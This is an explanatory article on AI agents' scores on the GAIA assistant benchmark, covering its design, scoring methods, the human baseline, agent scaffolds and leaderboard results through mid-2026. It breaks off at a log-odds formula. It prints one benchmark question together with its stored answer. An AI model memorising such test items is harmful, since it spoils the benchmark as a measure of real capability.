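# Progress of AI agents on the GAIA general-assistant benchmark since 2023

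## How GAIA works and what systems scored in November 2023

GAIA is a benchmark, a fixed set of 466 questions on which researchers compare general AI assistants with one another and with people. Most questions require a web search, a look at a file or picture, and several steps of reasoning, and each has one short correct answer. Researchers at Meta, the AI platform Hugging Face and AutoGPT, an open-source software project, released it in November 2023. In *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) reported that people answered 92% of the questions correctly. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, answered about 15% correctly using plugins, which are add-on tools such as a web browser.

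GAIA tests agents. An agent is a language model that uses tools (a browser, code, file readers) and takes several steps by itself to finish a task. The scaffold, sometimes called a harness, is the software that gives the model tools, plans its steps and checks its answers. A GAIA score measures the model and the scaffold together, and an error in either one means no credit for the question.

### Why the questions are easy for people

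Most designers of new benchmarks in 2023 were writing harder exams because the older ones were close to saturation, the point at which top scores are too near the maximum to distinguish between systems. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects including law and the sciences, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, compared with 34.5% for non-specialists and an estimated 89.8% for experts.

Mialon and colleagues thought harder exams were the wrong response. Tasks that are hard for people are often not hard for language models, so models may soon do well on an expert exam. If the tasks keep getting harder, eventually almost nobody will be able to mark the answers, which might be whole books or solutions to mathematical problems that only a few people in the world can solve. A second language model could mark them, but it would have to be stronger than the model being tested, and models used as markers have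 biases, such as favoring whichever answer comes first.

GAIA's tasks are simple in concept but tedious, and success depends on getting a long sequence of small actions right. "GAIA: a benchmark for General AI Assistants" compares this to proof of work in computing, where an answer takes a lot of computation to produce but is easy to check. Guessing is also almost useless, because a question may ask for a surname and a four-digit number instead of offering a few choices, one of which could be picked by luck.

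"GAIA: A Benchmark for General AI Assistants" says that solving the benchmark would be a milestone in AI research, and argues that artificial general intelligence depends on a system being as robust as an average person on questions like these. The paper also relates GAIA to two existing ways of measuring AI progress. One is "t-AGI", a system that on most tasks beats most human experts who have time *t* to do them; GAIA's annotators needed roughly 6 to 17 minutes per question. The other ranks AI systems by generality and skill, and the paper places a system that solves GAIA at "competent", one level above ChatGPT.

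The t-AGI comparison overstates what GAIA tests, because its annotators were not working as experts and finding and combining facts is a small part of "most tasks". The questions are all in English, and none requires an agent to do more on a website than click, so agents never have to upload, post or book anything. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2024) were more careful in the version of *GAIA* they presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They still held that any system able to solve GAIA would be an excellent assistant, but added that the field had yet to define a "truly general" one.

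### One question, step by step

One of the sample questions, at the hardest level, starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006. Two astronauts are visible in it, one much smaller than the other. The question is which member of the smaller astronaut's NASA group had spent the least time in space as of August 2023, leaving out anyone who never flew, and how many minutes that was. The correct answer is "White; 5876". An agent might get there like this:

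1. **Find the picture.** NASA's *Apollo 12* page shows Alan Bean on the Moon. Charles "Pete" Conrad, who took the photograph, appears as a reflection in Bean's helmet.
2. **Work out who looks smaller.** It is Conrad, the reflection. An agent that cannot process images might still infer this from the caption, but Bean is the obvious subject of the photograph. If the agent picks Bean, it goes on to search the astronaut group of 1963 when it needs the group of 1962, and nothing it does afterwards can save the answer.
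3. **List the group.** NASA chose nine men in 1962, Conrad among them.
4. **Apply the exclusion.** Elliot See, one of the nine, died before he could fly in space. An agent that loses track of this condition finds a minimum of zero minutes and answers "See".
5. **Compare the other eight.** Ed White has the shortest total, at 4 days, 1 hour and 56 minutes. There is a decoy here too, since biographies of White also list 36 minutes of spacewalking.
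6. **Convert and format.** Four days are 5,760 minutes, and another 116 make 5,876. The surname goes first, then a semicolon, then the number.

None of this is hard for a patient person with a browser, but an agent's chance of making a mistake grows with each step. If it gets each of six steps right 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, it gets the whole question right only 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

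The question also had a flaw. Its 2023 wording required commas as thousands separators, which would give "5,876", but the stored answer has no comma. Mialon and colleagues dropped that requirement from the ICLR version.

### Levels, sets and scoring

GAIA has three levels of difficulty, based on the number of steps and tools that the human annotators used. Level 1 questions generally need at most one tool and no more than five steps. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools. Level 3 questions are for "a near perfect general assistant" and may need any number of steps and tools.

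These definitions are loose. For example, one sample Level 1 question asks for the enrolment count of a clinical trial on acne patients, and the annotator's record for it lists eight steps. According to the annotators' records, 355 of the 466 questions need web browsing, 154 need code or calculation, 138 involve images, sound or video, and 129 involve reading files of various types.

GAIA's 466 questions are split into a validation set and a test set. The validation answers are public, so developers can score their own systems. Hugging Face publishes the test questions but withholds the answers, and scores submissions on an official leaderboard. *Agent KB* (2025), a paper on reusing experience between agents, gives the number of validation questions at each difficulty level. Subtracting these from the overall total for each level gives the test set counts.

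| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 53 | 86 | 26 | 165 |
| Test set | 93 | 159 | 49 | 301 |
| Both | 146 | 245 | 75 | 466 |

Mialon and colleagues give the totals as 166 and 300. The earliest test scores are consistent with a test set of 300 questions, 48 of them at Level 3, so one Level 3 question probably accounts for the difference.

Scoring is automatic and requires a nearly exact match. According to Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard*, a program standardizes the format of the system's answer and the stored one by type (number, string or list), then compares them. A stray dollar sign doesn't make an answer wrong. There is no partial credit, and the reasoning is not scored. An agent that identifies White but gets the minutes wrong scores zero.

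Developers also differ in how many attempts they count, and this matters a great deal when comparing results:

- **pass@1** is the share of questions that a system answers correctly in a single attempt.
- **pass@N** is the share for which at least one of N attempts is correct. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a technical report on one agent, defines it this way and reports pass@1 unless it states otherwise.
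- **cons@64** is the share that a system answers correctly when it makes 64 attempts and submits the most common answer.

An agent with an even chance of success on every question has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@3 of 87.5%, because all three attempts fail only one time in eight. The agent is no better in the second case, and a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of the three attempts to believe, so pass@N overstates how useful the agent is in practice. The cons@64 procedure needs no answer key, so a user could run it, at 64 times the cost. It removes scattered errors, but if the model makes the same mistake most of the time, the vote selects that mistake.

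### Where the 92% human score comes from

The human score comes from the process used to check the questions. Annotators from Surge AI, a data-labelling company, wrote most of the questions with the authors. For each of 623 draft questions, two new annotators answered independently to check that there was only one defensible answer. Both agreed with the question's writer on 55% of the drafts, only one agreed on 27%, and neither agreed on 18%.

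Mialon and colleagues counted a draft question as valid if both checkers gave the same answer as its writer, or if one did and the other had made a mistake. Of the drafts, 68% were valid as written (75% at Level 1, 68% at Level 2 and 47% at Level 3), and the team repaired or discarded the rest. The human score is the share of all the checkers' attempts at valid questions that were correct, which was 93.9% at Level 1, 91.8% at Level 2 and 87.3% at Level 3. Overall, the checkers missed 8%, which the team attributed to inadvertent mistakes.

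This makes the figure much less reliable than it looks on a chart. The calculation excludes any draft that both checkers got wrong, even if the question was valid but hard, which raises the score. It also leaves out some 40 of the final 466 questions, presumably repaired drafts, because only about 424 drafts passed as written. The checkers were not a sample of the public, since they all lived in the United States and the paper lists only degree holders among them.

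The times are also rough. The checkers took an average of 6.8 minutes at Level 1, 10.5 at Level 2 and 17.7 at Level 3, but they were not under pressure to finish quickly. The *GAIA* page in the documentation for EvalScope, a benchmarking tool, reproduces one question writer's record. It lists "20 Minutes" under "How long did this take?", which looks like the writer's own estimate.

Even with these caveats, the basic finding holds that educated people with a browser get nearly all of these questions right. But because of them, we can conclude very little from a system scoring a point or two above or below the human score.

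### The first results

Mialon and colleagues tested GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4 Turbo without tools, and AutoGPT, an agent that ran on GPT-4 and chose its own tools. They also typed the questions into a search engine and checked whether the first page of results was enough to answer them. In the table, the column for all 466 questions weights each level by its number of questions. The validation scores come from Hugging Face's results file, and the test scores come from *MMAC-Copilot* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a later agent.

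| Score in % | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All 466 | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 7.4 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| AutoGPT | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.0 | 5.5 | 0 | 7.0 | 9.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 with chosen plugins | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 | 14.6 | – | – |
| Human annotators | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 | 92 | – | – |

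The search engine's failure beyond Level 1 is a good sign for the benchmark's design, since it means a simple search did not turn up the answers. GPT-4 without tools still solved a few questions for which the annotators had browsed the web, mostly because it had memorised the facts it needed to combine. The paper averages three runs for the two models without tools, while the authors' leaderboard entries show only the best run, which probably explains part of the gap between the columns.

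AutoGPT was the only system in the table that fits the definition of an agent. At Level 2 it scored lower than GPT-4 with no tools, and it took almost 12 minutes per question. "GAIA: A Benchmark for General AI Assistants" suggests that the way AutoGPT called the model may explain the poor results.

The widely quoted 15% score was for GPT-4 with plugins, which the researchers tested by typing questions into ChatGPT because OpenAI offered no programming interface for it. For each question, a person chose the tools the model was likely to need, either a mode for running code and reading files or up to three third-party plugins. This meant a human did part of what GAIA is supposed to test, which is choosing the right tools. Mialon and colleagues called the score an "oracle" estimate of what GPT-4 might do with stable, automatically selected plugins, and warned that others could not easily reproduce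 it because plugins kept changing or disappearing from the store.

A second problem with using 14.6% as a starting point is that it belongs to neither the validation series nor the test series, though Hugging Face lists it among the validation results and Song and colleagues list it among the test results. The figure fits the level sizes of the full benchmark, where 30.3% of 146 questions and 9.7% of 245 make about 68 correct answers out of 466, or 14.6%. The same success rates would give 14.8% with the validation set's level sizes and 14.5% with the test set's.

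The choice of baseline matters more than these small differences. Among systems that ran without a person choosing their tools, GPT-4 Turbo with no tools scored highest in November 2023, with 9.7% on the validation set and 6.7% on the test set. Agents passed even the higher baseline of 14.6% within a few months.

Mialon and colleagues expected GAIA to decay. "Static benchmarks are broken benchmarks in the making," they wrote, warning that the answers could leak into training data and that web pages the questions rely on could disappear. To guard against both, they required annotators to write questions whose answers did not appear online in plain text, and to prefer sources likely to survive. They also suggested replacing broken questions every year. Both predictions came true, as copies of the answers turned up online and anivenu (2026), in *GAIA-Verified*, judged 27 of the 165 validation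 questions defective, mostly because of changed web pages or faulty wording.

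## Agents with tools rise from 15% to 67%, January 2024 to February 2025

FRIDAY was the first agent to beat the 15% baseline by a wide margin, answering 34.5% of the validation questions correctly in January 2024. It ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which had scored 9.7% without tools two months earlier. *OS-Copilot* (2024) describes how FRIDAY writes its own tools. If it has no suitable tool for a step, it writes and runs a short Python program, and another call to the model checks whether the step worked. FRIDAY gets up to three attempts at each step. The model also grades each working program from 0 to 10, and FRIDAY keeps those scoring above 8 for later tasks.

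Five more systems took the lead on the validation set over the next nine months. These scores, in percent, come from Hugging Face's results file.

| Date (2024) | System | Main model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January | FRIDAY | GPT-4 Turbo | 45.3 | 34.9 | 11.5 | 34.5 |
| 1 March | Microsoft's AutoGen system | GPT-4 Turbo | 54.7 | 38.4 | 11.5 | 39.4 |
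| 28 May | AgentIM v1.1 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50.9 | 40.7 | 15.4 | 40.0 |
| 26 June | Hugging Face Agents | GPT-4o | 58.5 | 43.0 | 19.2 | 44.2 |
| 15 October | Magentic-One (Microsoft) | GPT-4o and o1-preview | 56.6 | 46.5 | 23.1 | 46.1 |
| 16 October | Trase Agent v0.2 | GPT-4o, o1-preview and Gemini | 58.5 | 46.5 | 26.9 | 47.3 |

Trase v0.2 answered 21 more of the 165 questions correctly than FRIDAY. With so few questions, a score near 45% has a margin of error of almost 8 points either way, so the order of neighbouring systems in the table is unreliable.

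### A coordinator with specialists

Microsoft built its March entry with AutoGen, its open-source library for coordinating several agents. Fourney's *AutoGen Update* describes a team of four: a general assistant, an agent that browses the web, a terminal that runs code, and an orchestrator that directs the others. Microsoft later developed this design into Magentic-One, which Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Magentic-One*.

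When Magentic-One receives a question, its Orchestrator first writes a "task ledger", a working list of known facts, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses. It then writes a plan that divides the steps among four specialists. WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer reads documents, images and audio, Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal runs them. At each step, the Orchestrator fills in a "progress ledger", which records whether the task is finished, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what that agent should do.

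Listing the guesses separately lets the model use uncertain recollections without treating them as facts. On the question about the two astronauts, for example, "the smaller one is Bean" could remain a guess until WebSurfer found the caption. The Orchestrator also counts stalled steps. When the count goes above two, the Orchestrator reviews what went wrong, revises the ledger and the plan, and restarts the other agents with their memory cleared.

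Fourney and colleagues measured how much these parts mattered by removing them and rerunning the validation set with GPT-4o. Without the ledgers and the planning, the score fell by 31%, from 37% to about 25%. Removing specialists lowered the score by between 21% (Coder and ComputerTerminal) and 39% (FileSurfer). The remaining agents sometimes compensated. In one case where they could not run code, FileSurfer read the program and predicted its output.

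### An agent that acts by writing code

In 2024, agents normally requested tools in JSON, a structured text format, usually with one request per step. The agent in Hugging Face's *Our Transformers Code Agent beats the GAIA benchmark!* (2024) writes Python instead. One short program can run twenty searches that would take twenty JSON requests, and the agent can store each result under a name and reuse it.

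This system also had a manager, which passed web searches to a second agent. The second agent returned only the useful findings, because most text on a web page is irrelevant and would clutter the manager's working memory. Every two steps, the manager rewrote its summary of the facts and its plan. The developers found that scores rose when they hid the previous plan from the model, probably because the model tended to reuse an old plan when it should have reconsidered.

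Hugging Face took the browser and the file reader largely from Microsoft's March entry. The browser converted pages to text and couldn't run JavaScript or accept cookies, so it couldn't read many pages.

### Lower scores on the test set

All the scores so far are for questions with public answers. Fourney and colleagues also listed test-set scores as of October 2024. The table compares these with validation scores for six entries that used the same models on both sets. All six scored lower on the test set, including omne, an agent from the Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute. Another agent, Sibyl, scored higher on the test set (34.6%, against 29.7% on validation), but its test entry used a newer model.

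| Score in % | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| FRIDAY | 34.5 | 24.3 |
| Hugging Face Agents with GPT-4o | 44.2 | 33.3 |
| Magentic-One with GPT-4o | 37.0 | 32.3 |
| Magentic-One with GPT-4o and o1-preview | 46.1 | 38.0 |
| Trase Agent v0.2 | 47.3 | 39.5 |
| omne v0.1 | 46.1 | 40.5 |

The most likely reason is that developers tune their agents on the validation set. They can check the agent's answers as often as they like and fix whatever goes wrong, so the agent ends up fitting those questions better than new ones. FRIDAY built nine of its 13 tools while practising on the validation set, and those nine helped only a little on unseen questions. Based on the scores for each level in *OS-Copilot*, FRIDAY got 73 of the 301 test questions right with them and 65 without.

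Fourney and colleagues found a similar effect on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. They split the tasks into two parts and debugged Magentic-One on only one of them. It then scored 35.1% on that part and 30.5% on the other.

Tuning probably doesn't explain the whole difference. GPT-4 Turbo without tools also scored lower on the test set in 2023 (6.7%, against 9.7% on validation), before anyone had built an agent around it. The validation questions may be a little easier for language models.

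Fourney said that the March entry led by about 8 points and more than doubled the best Level 3 score, and AG2's *What's New in AutoGen?* (2024) reported "a big leap" at all three levels. These claims must refer to GAIA's test set, because on the validation set the lead was only 5 points, and both FRIDAY and the AutoGen system answered three of the 26 Level 3 questions.

### Better models or better scaffolds?

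The effect of scaffolds is clearest with GPT-4 Turbo. Hugging Face's file lists five scaffolds that used it between January and May 2024, with validation scores from 17.6% to 40.0%. The highest was four times the model's score without tools. OpenAI updated GPT-4 Turbo during those months, but the updates probably don't account for much of a gain this large.

Agents with newer models didn't always score higher either. Four scaffolds using GPT-4o scored between 33.9% and 44.2%, and the weakest scored lower than the best GPT-4 Turbo agents.

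Magentic-One comes closest to showing the effect of changing the model while keeping the scaffold the same. Microsoft first entered it with GPT-4o in every role that needed a model, then replaced GPT-4o with o1-preview in the Coder and in the part of the Orchestrator that writes the ledger and the plan. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering. The validation score rose from 37.0% to 46.1% and the test score from 32.3% to 38.0%.

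On the validation set, o1-preview added 11 correct answers at Level 2 but only one at Level 1, while on the test set it added seven at Level 2 and eight at Level 1. Across both sets, accuracy rose 7 points, from 34.0% to 40.9%, which is a safer estimate of the gain than the 9 points from validation alone. The gain may also be specific to GAIA. On AssistantBench, another set of web research questions, changing the model raised accuracy by only 2.4 points, and Fourney and colleagues suspect that GAIA has more of the logic puzzles that o1 is good at.

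The gain was much larger for Hugging Face Agents, which scored 17.0% in May 2024 with Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, and 44.2% in June with GPT-4o. But much more than the main model changed. The May system also used two other open models, Command R+ for browsing and the small Idefics2 for images, according to *授权调用*, the Chinese edition of Hugging Face's post on that system. The post describes no planning step, while the June system replanned every few steps. Hugging Face names only GPT-4o as the model for June, so the browsing and image models probably changed as well. The 27-point gain therefore reflects both better models in several roles and a better scaffold.

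There may be no general way to divide the credit between model and scaffold, because a scaffold that helps one model can hurt another. In a smaller test with only a calculator and a basic search tool, Hugging Face found that writing actions as code helped Llama 3 70B but hurt the weaker Mixtral-8x7B, because Mixtral often wrote faulty code.

### The jump in December 2024

The largest jump of the period came at the end of 2024. The best test score in October was omne's 40.5%. In December the software company H2O.ai announced that its agent h2oGPTe had scored 65%. *H2O.ai Tops GAIA Leaderboard* (McKinney, 2024) put the nearest rival, Google's Langfun agent, at 49%. The two December figures are presumably test scores, since McKinney compares them with other systems' test scores.

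h2oGPTe was nearly the opposite of Magentic-One. It was a single agent with no orchestrator and no ledgers, which wrote code and had a large collection of tools. Its main model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. McKinney argued for keeping the scaffold thin, because developers can spend months on an elaborate one only for the next model to do the same things unaided.

The score is some evidence for this view, but McKinney reports no run with an older model or a heavier scaffold that would test it. h2oGPTe also took a majority vote over three samples to reach 65%, so the figure is not a pass@1 score.

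### OpenAI's deep research

Until then, most developers had built tools around a general-purpose model. Trase, however, fine-tuned its model on records of solved problems, according to Red Cell Partners' *Trase Tops GAIA Leaderboard*. OpenAI took this approach much further with deep research, an agent it released in ChatGPT on 2 February 2025.

Deep research ran on a version of o3, the successor to o1. OpenAI trained the model on hard questions that required a browser and Python. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training reinforces the behaviour that led to success. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) says the model learned to plan a search over many steps, to backtrack, and to change course when it found something unexpected. Magentic-One had needed ledgers and a stall counter to do this. Each query took 5 to 30 minutes.

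OpenAI gave these GAIA scores, after blocking several websites where it had found the answers:

| Score in % | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best | 67.92 | 67.44 | 42.31 | 63.64 |
| Deep research, pass@1 | 74.29 | 69.06 | 47.60 | 67.36 |
| Deep research, cons@64 | 78.66 | 73.21 | 58.03 | 72.57 |

With a single attempt, deep research beat the previous best by 3.7 points, or about six questions. So most of the rise from Trase's 47.3% in October happened before deep research appeared. OpenAI doesn't name the previous leader, but h2oGPTe is an obvious candidate.

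The announcement also doesn't mention which set of questions these scores are for. We can work it out, because the average depends on how many questions each level has. The validation set has 53, 86 and 26 questions at the three levels, which gives

(53 × 74.29 + 86 × 69.06 + 26 × 47.60) / 165 = 67.36,

exactly the published average. The test set's 93, 159 and 49 questions would give 67.18. For cons@64, the validation weights give 72.57, again an exact match, and the test weights give 72.42. The previous best fits as well, since its percentages correspond to 36 of 53, 58 of 86 and 11 of 26 questions, or 105 of 165 in total.

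The 67.4% can therefore be compared directly with Trase's 47.3%, but not with omne's 40.5% or h2oGPTe's 65%. The six earlier systems compared above scored between 5 and 11 points lower on the test set than on validation. If deep research's score had dropped as much, its single-attempt test score would have been between 56% and 63%, below the score H2O.ai had announced in December. This estimate is rough, because the drop would be smaller if OpenAI had tuned the agent less closely to the validation questions.

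### An open version in 24 hours

OpenAI revealed little about the software around its model, so a team at Hugging Face gave itself 24 hours to build an open equivalent. Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025), published two days after OpenAI's announcement, reports a score of 55.15% on the validation set, or 91 of 165 questions. The team took the text browser and file reader from Magentic-One, hardly changed them, and combined them with its own code-writing agent. Magentic-One had scored 46.1%.

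Hugging Face credited most of the improvement to having the agent write its actions as code. When the team made the same system write them in JSON, the score dropped to 33%. This is a rare test of a large scaffold change with everything else held constant, but it probably exaggerates the value of code. Magentic-One scored 13 points higher than the JSON version even though its Orchestrator and WebSurfer did not act through code, so the JSON version was probably a weak agent.

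Deep research remained 12 points ahead. The Decoder's *Hugging Face works to replicate OpenAI's Deep Research capabilities* pointed to a difference in models, saying that Hugging Face used open models while OpenAI used a specially trained o3. The point about o3 is fair, but Hugging Face's 55% probably came from a proprietary model too, since the company listed switching to open models among its next steps. Hugging Face expected better browsing to close part of the gap, since its agent could only read pages as text.

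### What remained hard

Level 3 scores rose substantially but stayed far below both the Level 1 and 2 scores and the 87.3% that GAIA's annotators scored on Level 3. In October 2024, the best Level 3 validation score was 26.9%, from Trase v0.2, which answered seven of the 26 questions correctly. Deep research reached 47.6% in February 2025. Its Level 2 score was 5 points below its Level 1 score, and its Level 3 score was another 21 points lower.

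The number of steps each question takes explains some of this. According to McKinney, a person needs up to 50 steps to answer a Level 3 question and about five to answer a Level 1 question. If an agent got each step right 98% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete about 90% of five-step tasks and about 36% of 50-step tasks.

Voting helped most at Level 3, as we would expect if scattered mistakes like these were the main problem. With cons@64, deep research's score rose by about 4 points at Levels 1 and 2 and by 10 points at Level 3, to 58%. Its most common answer was still wrong on roughly four in ten Level 3 questions.

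## Leaderboard entries reach the human score, March 2025 to 2026

Soon after OpenAI released deep research, Trase returned to the top of GAIA's official test leaderboard with 66.78%, or 201 of 301 questions. Red Cell Partners' *Trase Tops Hugging Face Leaderboard Again* refers to OpenAI's result "in February", so Trase's result probably dates from March 2025 or later. By June 2026 the top score was 93.36%, above the 92% that GAIA's annotators scored when they checked the questions.

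The table lists the main entries. Hugging Face gives the exact date of the last one, and *Lemon Agent Technical Report* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the date of the Lemon Agent entry. The other 2026 rows come from Steel.dev's *GAIA* tracker (2026), which copied the leaderboard by 16 April but left out the entry dates.

| Date | System | Correct of 301 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| About March 2025 | Trase | 201 | 66.78% |
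| By 6 February 2026 | Lemon Agent (Lenovo) | 275 | 91.36% |
| By 16 April 2026 | Nemotron-ToolOrchestra (NVIDIA) | 272 | 90.37% |
| By 16 April 2026 | openJiuwen-deepagent (Suzhou AI Lab and Shuqian Tech) | 278 | 92.36% |
| By 16 April 2026 | OPS-Agentic-Search (Alibaba Cloud) | 278 | 92.36% |
| 3 June 2026 | CustomGPT.ai Research Lab | 281 | 93.36% |

Jiang and colleagues still called 91.36% the state of the art on 6 February, so both 92.36% entries were probably added between then and mid-April. A July 2026 copy of the official leaderboard has no score above 93.36%.

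The top scores from the middle of 2025 are harder to reconstruct. AWorld (2025), an open-source agent project, announced in August that its system had reached first place. The lowest-scoring official submissions on Steel.dev's list are Co-Sight, from the telecoms company ZTE, at 87.04%, and JoinAI V1.1 at 86.71%. The newest outside model in JoinAI's system was DeepSeek V3.1, released in August 2025, so the top score may have reached the high 80s that autumn. Other teams scored much lower. *JoyAgent-JDGenie*, for example, reported 67.1% on the test set in October, compared with a pass@1 score of 75.2% on validation.

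### Manus and the 86.5% score

Steel.dev lists Manus, an agent that the startup Monica launched in March 2025, at 86.5% overall. If this much earlier score were right, it would contradict this timeline and would have put Manus 20 points ahead of Trase.

*AgentOrchestra* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) breaks the Manus result down by level: 86.5% at Level 1, 70.1% at Level 2 and 57.7% at Level 3. The tracker therefore appears to have listed the Level 1 score as the overall score. Weighting the levels by their number of validation questions gives 73.4% (the paper reports 73.9%), about 6 points above deep research's single-attempt score. The paper also lists Manus among the validation results, so it doesn't belong in the test series.

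### How ToolOrchestra divides the work

Most of the leading systems combine models from several companies. Alibaba Cloud's entry used six model families, including Qwen, Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini. These systems must choose which model handles each step, and NVIDIA trained a small model to do this.

Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, describe the small model, Orchestrator, which has 8 billion parameters. It works in a loop:

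1. Orchestrator reads the question and the results so far, and reasons about what to do next.
2. It picks a tool and writes the request. The tools include web search, a Python environment, models that specialise in code or mathematics, and general models such as GPT-5. Each comes with a description of what it can do.
3. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the record.
4. The loop repeats until the task is finished or Orchestrator reaches 50 turns.

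For the question about the two astronauts, a router like this could use ordinary search to find the photograph's caption and the members of NASA's 1962 astronaut group. It might call a large model only to work out which astronaut looks smaller, then use Python to convert Ed White's time in space to minutes.

Su and colleagues trained Orchestrator by reinforcement learning. It makes several attempts at each practice task, and a wrong attempt earns zero. A correct attempt earns a reward for being right, plus smaller rewards for low cost, speed and using the tools the user prefers. The training program rescales each of these quantities so that the lowest value among the attempts becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

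Suppose three attempts cost 10, 40 and 5 cents, only the first two are correct, and cost has half the weight of correctness. The 10-cent attempt scores 1 + 0.5 × 0.86 = 1.43, the 40-cent attempt scores 1, and the 5-cent attempt scores 0 because it is wrong. Training then makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely, which favours calling an expensive model only when a cheaper tool would fail.

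The best measure of what this training adds is a comparison with Qwen3-8B, the model Su and colleagues started from, when both can use the same tools and larger models. Training raised accuracy from 68.9% to 76.3% on FRAMES, a set of fact-finding questions, and from 30.6% to 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The average cost per question fell from 27.6 cents to 9.2 cents.

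A stronger model is not necessarily a better router. GPT-5 scored 35.1% on Humanity's Last Exam alone with only basic tools, but 21.2% as a router, when it sent most of the work to its smaller relative GPT-5-mini.

None of these tests was GAIA, and NVIDIA's *ToolOrchestra* page lists web interaction among the areas the researchers had not evaluated. The 90.37% score shows that a small router can run a top GAIA system, but not how much of the score comes from the routing, since the router can pass the hard steps to frontier models.

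### What specialist agents add

Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence from GAIA itself. Their system, AgentOrchestra, has a planner that passes each part of a task to a specialist agent. They started with the planner alone and added the specialists one at a time, with these results on the test set:

| Agents in the system | Correct of 301 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 110 | 36.54% |
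| Web researcher added | 172 | 57.14% |
| Browser agent added | 219 | 72.76% |
| File and media analyser added | 238 | 79.07% |
| Tool generator added | 268 | 89.04% |

The tool generator writes a new tool when the system has no suitable one, much as FRIDAY did in 2024. It wrote more than 50 tools during the evaluation and raised the Level 3 score from 30 to 40 of 49 questions.

These gains depend on the order in which the team added the agents. The web researcher might have added less if the browser agent had already been there. The planner alone is also a weak starting point because it lacks the agents that search and browse the web. So the table shows how much agents need these abilities, but not that five agents are better than one with the same tools.

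The first version of *AgentOrchestra* appeared in June 2025, but the system that scored 89.04% ran mostly on Gemini 3 Flash, which Google did not release until that December.

### Cross-checking and fallback tools

Many top systems also check their own work. In AWorld's design, an Execution Agent does the task and calls a Guard Agent at key steps to verify and correct its reasoning. Alibaba Cloud describes a loop in which OPS-Agentic-Search checks its output against other evidence, finds errors, changes its strategy and tries again. *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026) describes a scaffold that treats every model output as wrong by default and checks it in four ways.

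Checking could help a lot on long tasks. If a checker caught and fixed half the errors of an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, the agent would complete about 61% of 50-step tasks instead of 36%. Real checkers probably do worse, because a model tends to miss the kinds of mistakes it makes. Using a different company's model as the checker may help. Neither Alibaba Cloud nor CustomGPT.ai gives a score with the checking turned off, so the actual gain is unclear.

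A fallback is another way to do a step when the first way fails. Lemon Agent tries to read a web page through one commercial service, then through a second, and finally with a plain web request. CustomGPT.ai uses seven layers for the same job. If three methods each failed 10% of the time, independently, all three would fail only once in 1,000 attempts. In practice the failures overlap, since every method that looks for the live version of a page fails if the page has been deleted.

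Such failures can easily lower a score by more than the gap between the top entries. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a study of a commercial agent, describes two runs in which infrastructure failures left three or four of the 53 Level 1 validation questions (6% to 8%) unanswered. Red Cell Partners also attributes part of Trase's improvement to finding and fixing cases where network errors had led to wrong answers.

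Better tools also help models read images. Jiang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro often misread small clocks in a large picture, because vision models shrink big images and lose detail. Lemon Agent prompts the model to locate the clock, crops that area from the original image, and gives the model the crop to read.

CustomGPT.ai attributes its result to the scaffold rather than to a bigger model. Its small team trained no model and spent about $7,000 on running models over five months, plus $23,000 on engineering. The system relied on frontier models, and CustomGPT.ai reports no run of the same scaffold with older ones, so it is unclear whether the scaffold or the models contributed more.

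### Results by level

The best systems now do almost as well on the hardest questions as on the rest. The numbers of correct answers are in parentheses.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentOrchestra | 98.9% (92/93) | 85.5% (136/159) | 81.6% (40/49) | 89.0% (268/301) |
| Lemon Agent | 96.8% (90/93) | 89.3% (142/159) | 87.8% (43/49) | 91.4% (275/301) |
| CustomGPT.ai | 97.8% (91/93) | 91.8% (146/159) | 89.8% (44/49) | 93.4% (281/301) |
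| Human annotators | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 92% |

Deep research scored 27 points lower at Level 3 than at Level 1 on the validation set, while CustomGPT.ai's system scored 8 points lower on the test set. The system's lead over the annotators is largest at Level 1, and it has no lead at Level 2. At Level 3 it answered 44 of 49 questions correctly, and the annotators' success rate would give about 43.

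The July 2026 copy of the leaderboard shows 87.76% at Level 3 for CustomGPT.ai, or 43 correct answers, which doesn't match the entry's other figures. With 91 and 146 correct at the first two levels, 43 at Level 3 would make 280 in total, or 93.02%, while 44 would give the published overall score of 93.36%. The same row lists NVIDIA's router among the models, so it probably mixes details from several entries.

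### How fast the scores rose

Percentage points are a poor measure of speed near the top of a scale. A rise from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of a system's errors, while a rise from 85% to 95% removes two thirds of them, yet both are 10 points. Log-odds handle this better. The odds are the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

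log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

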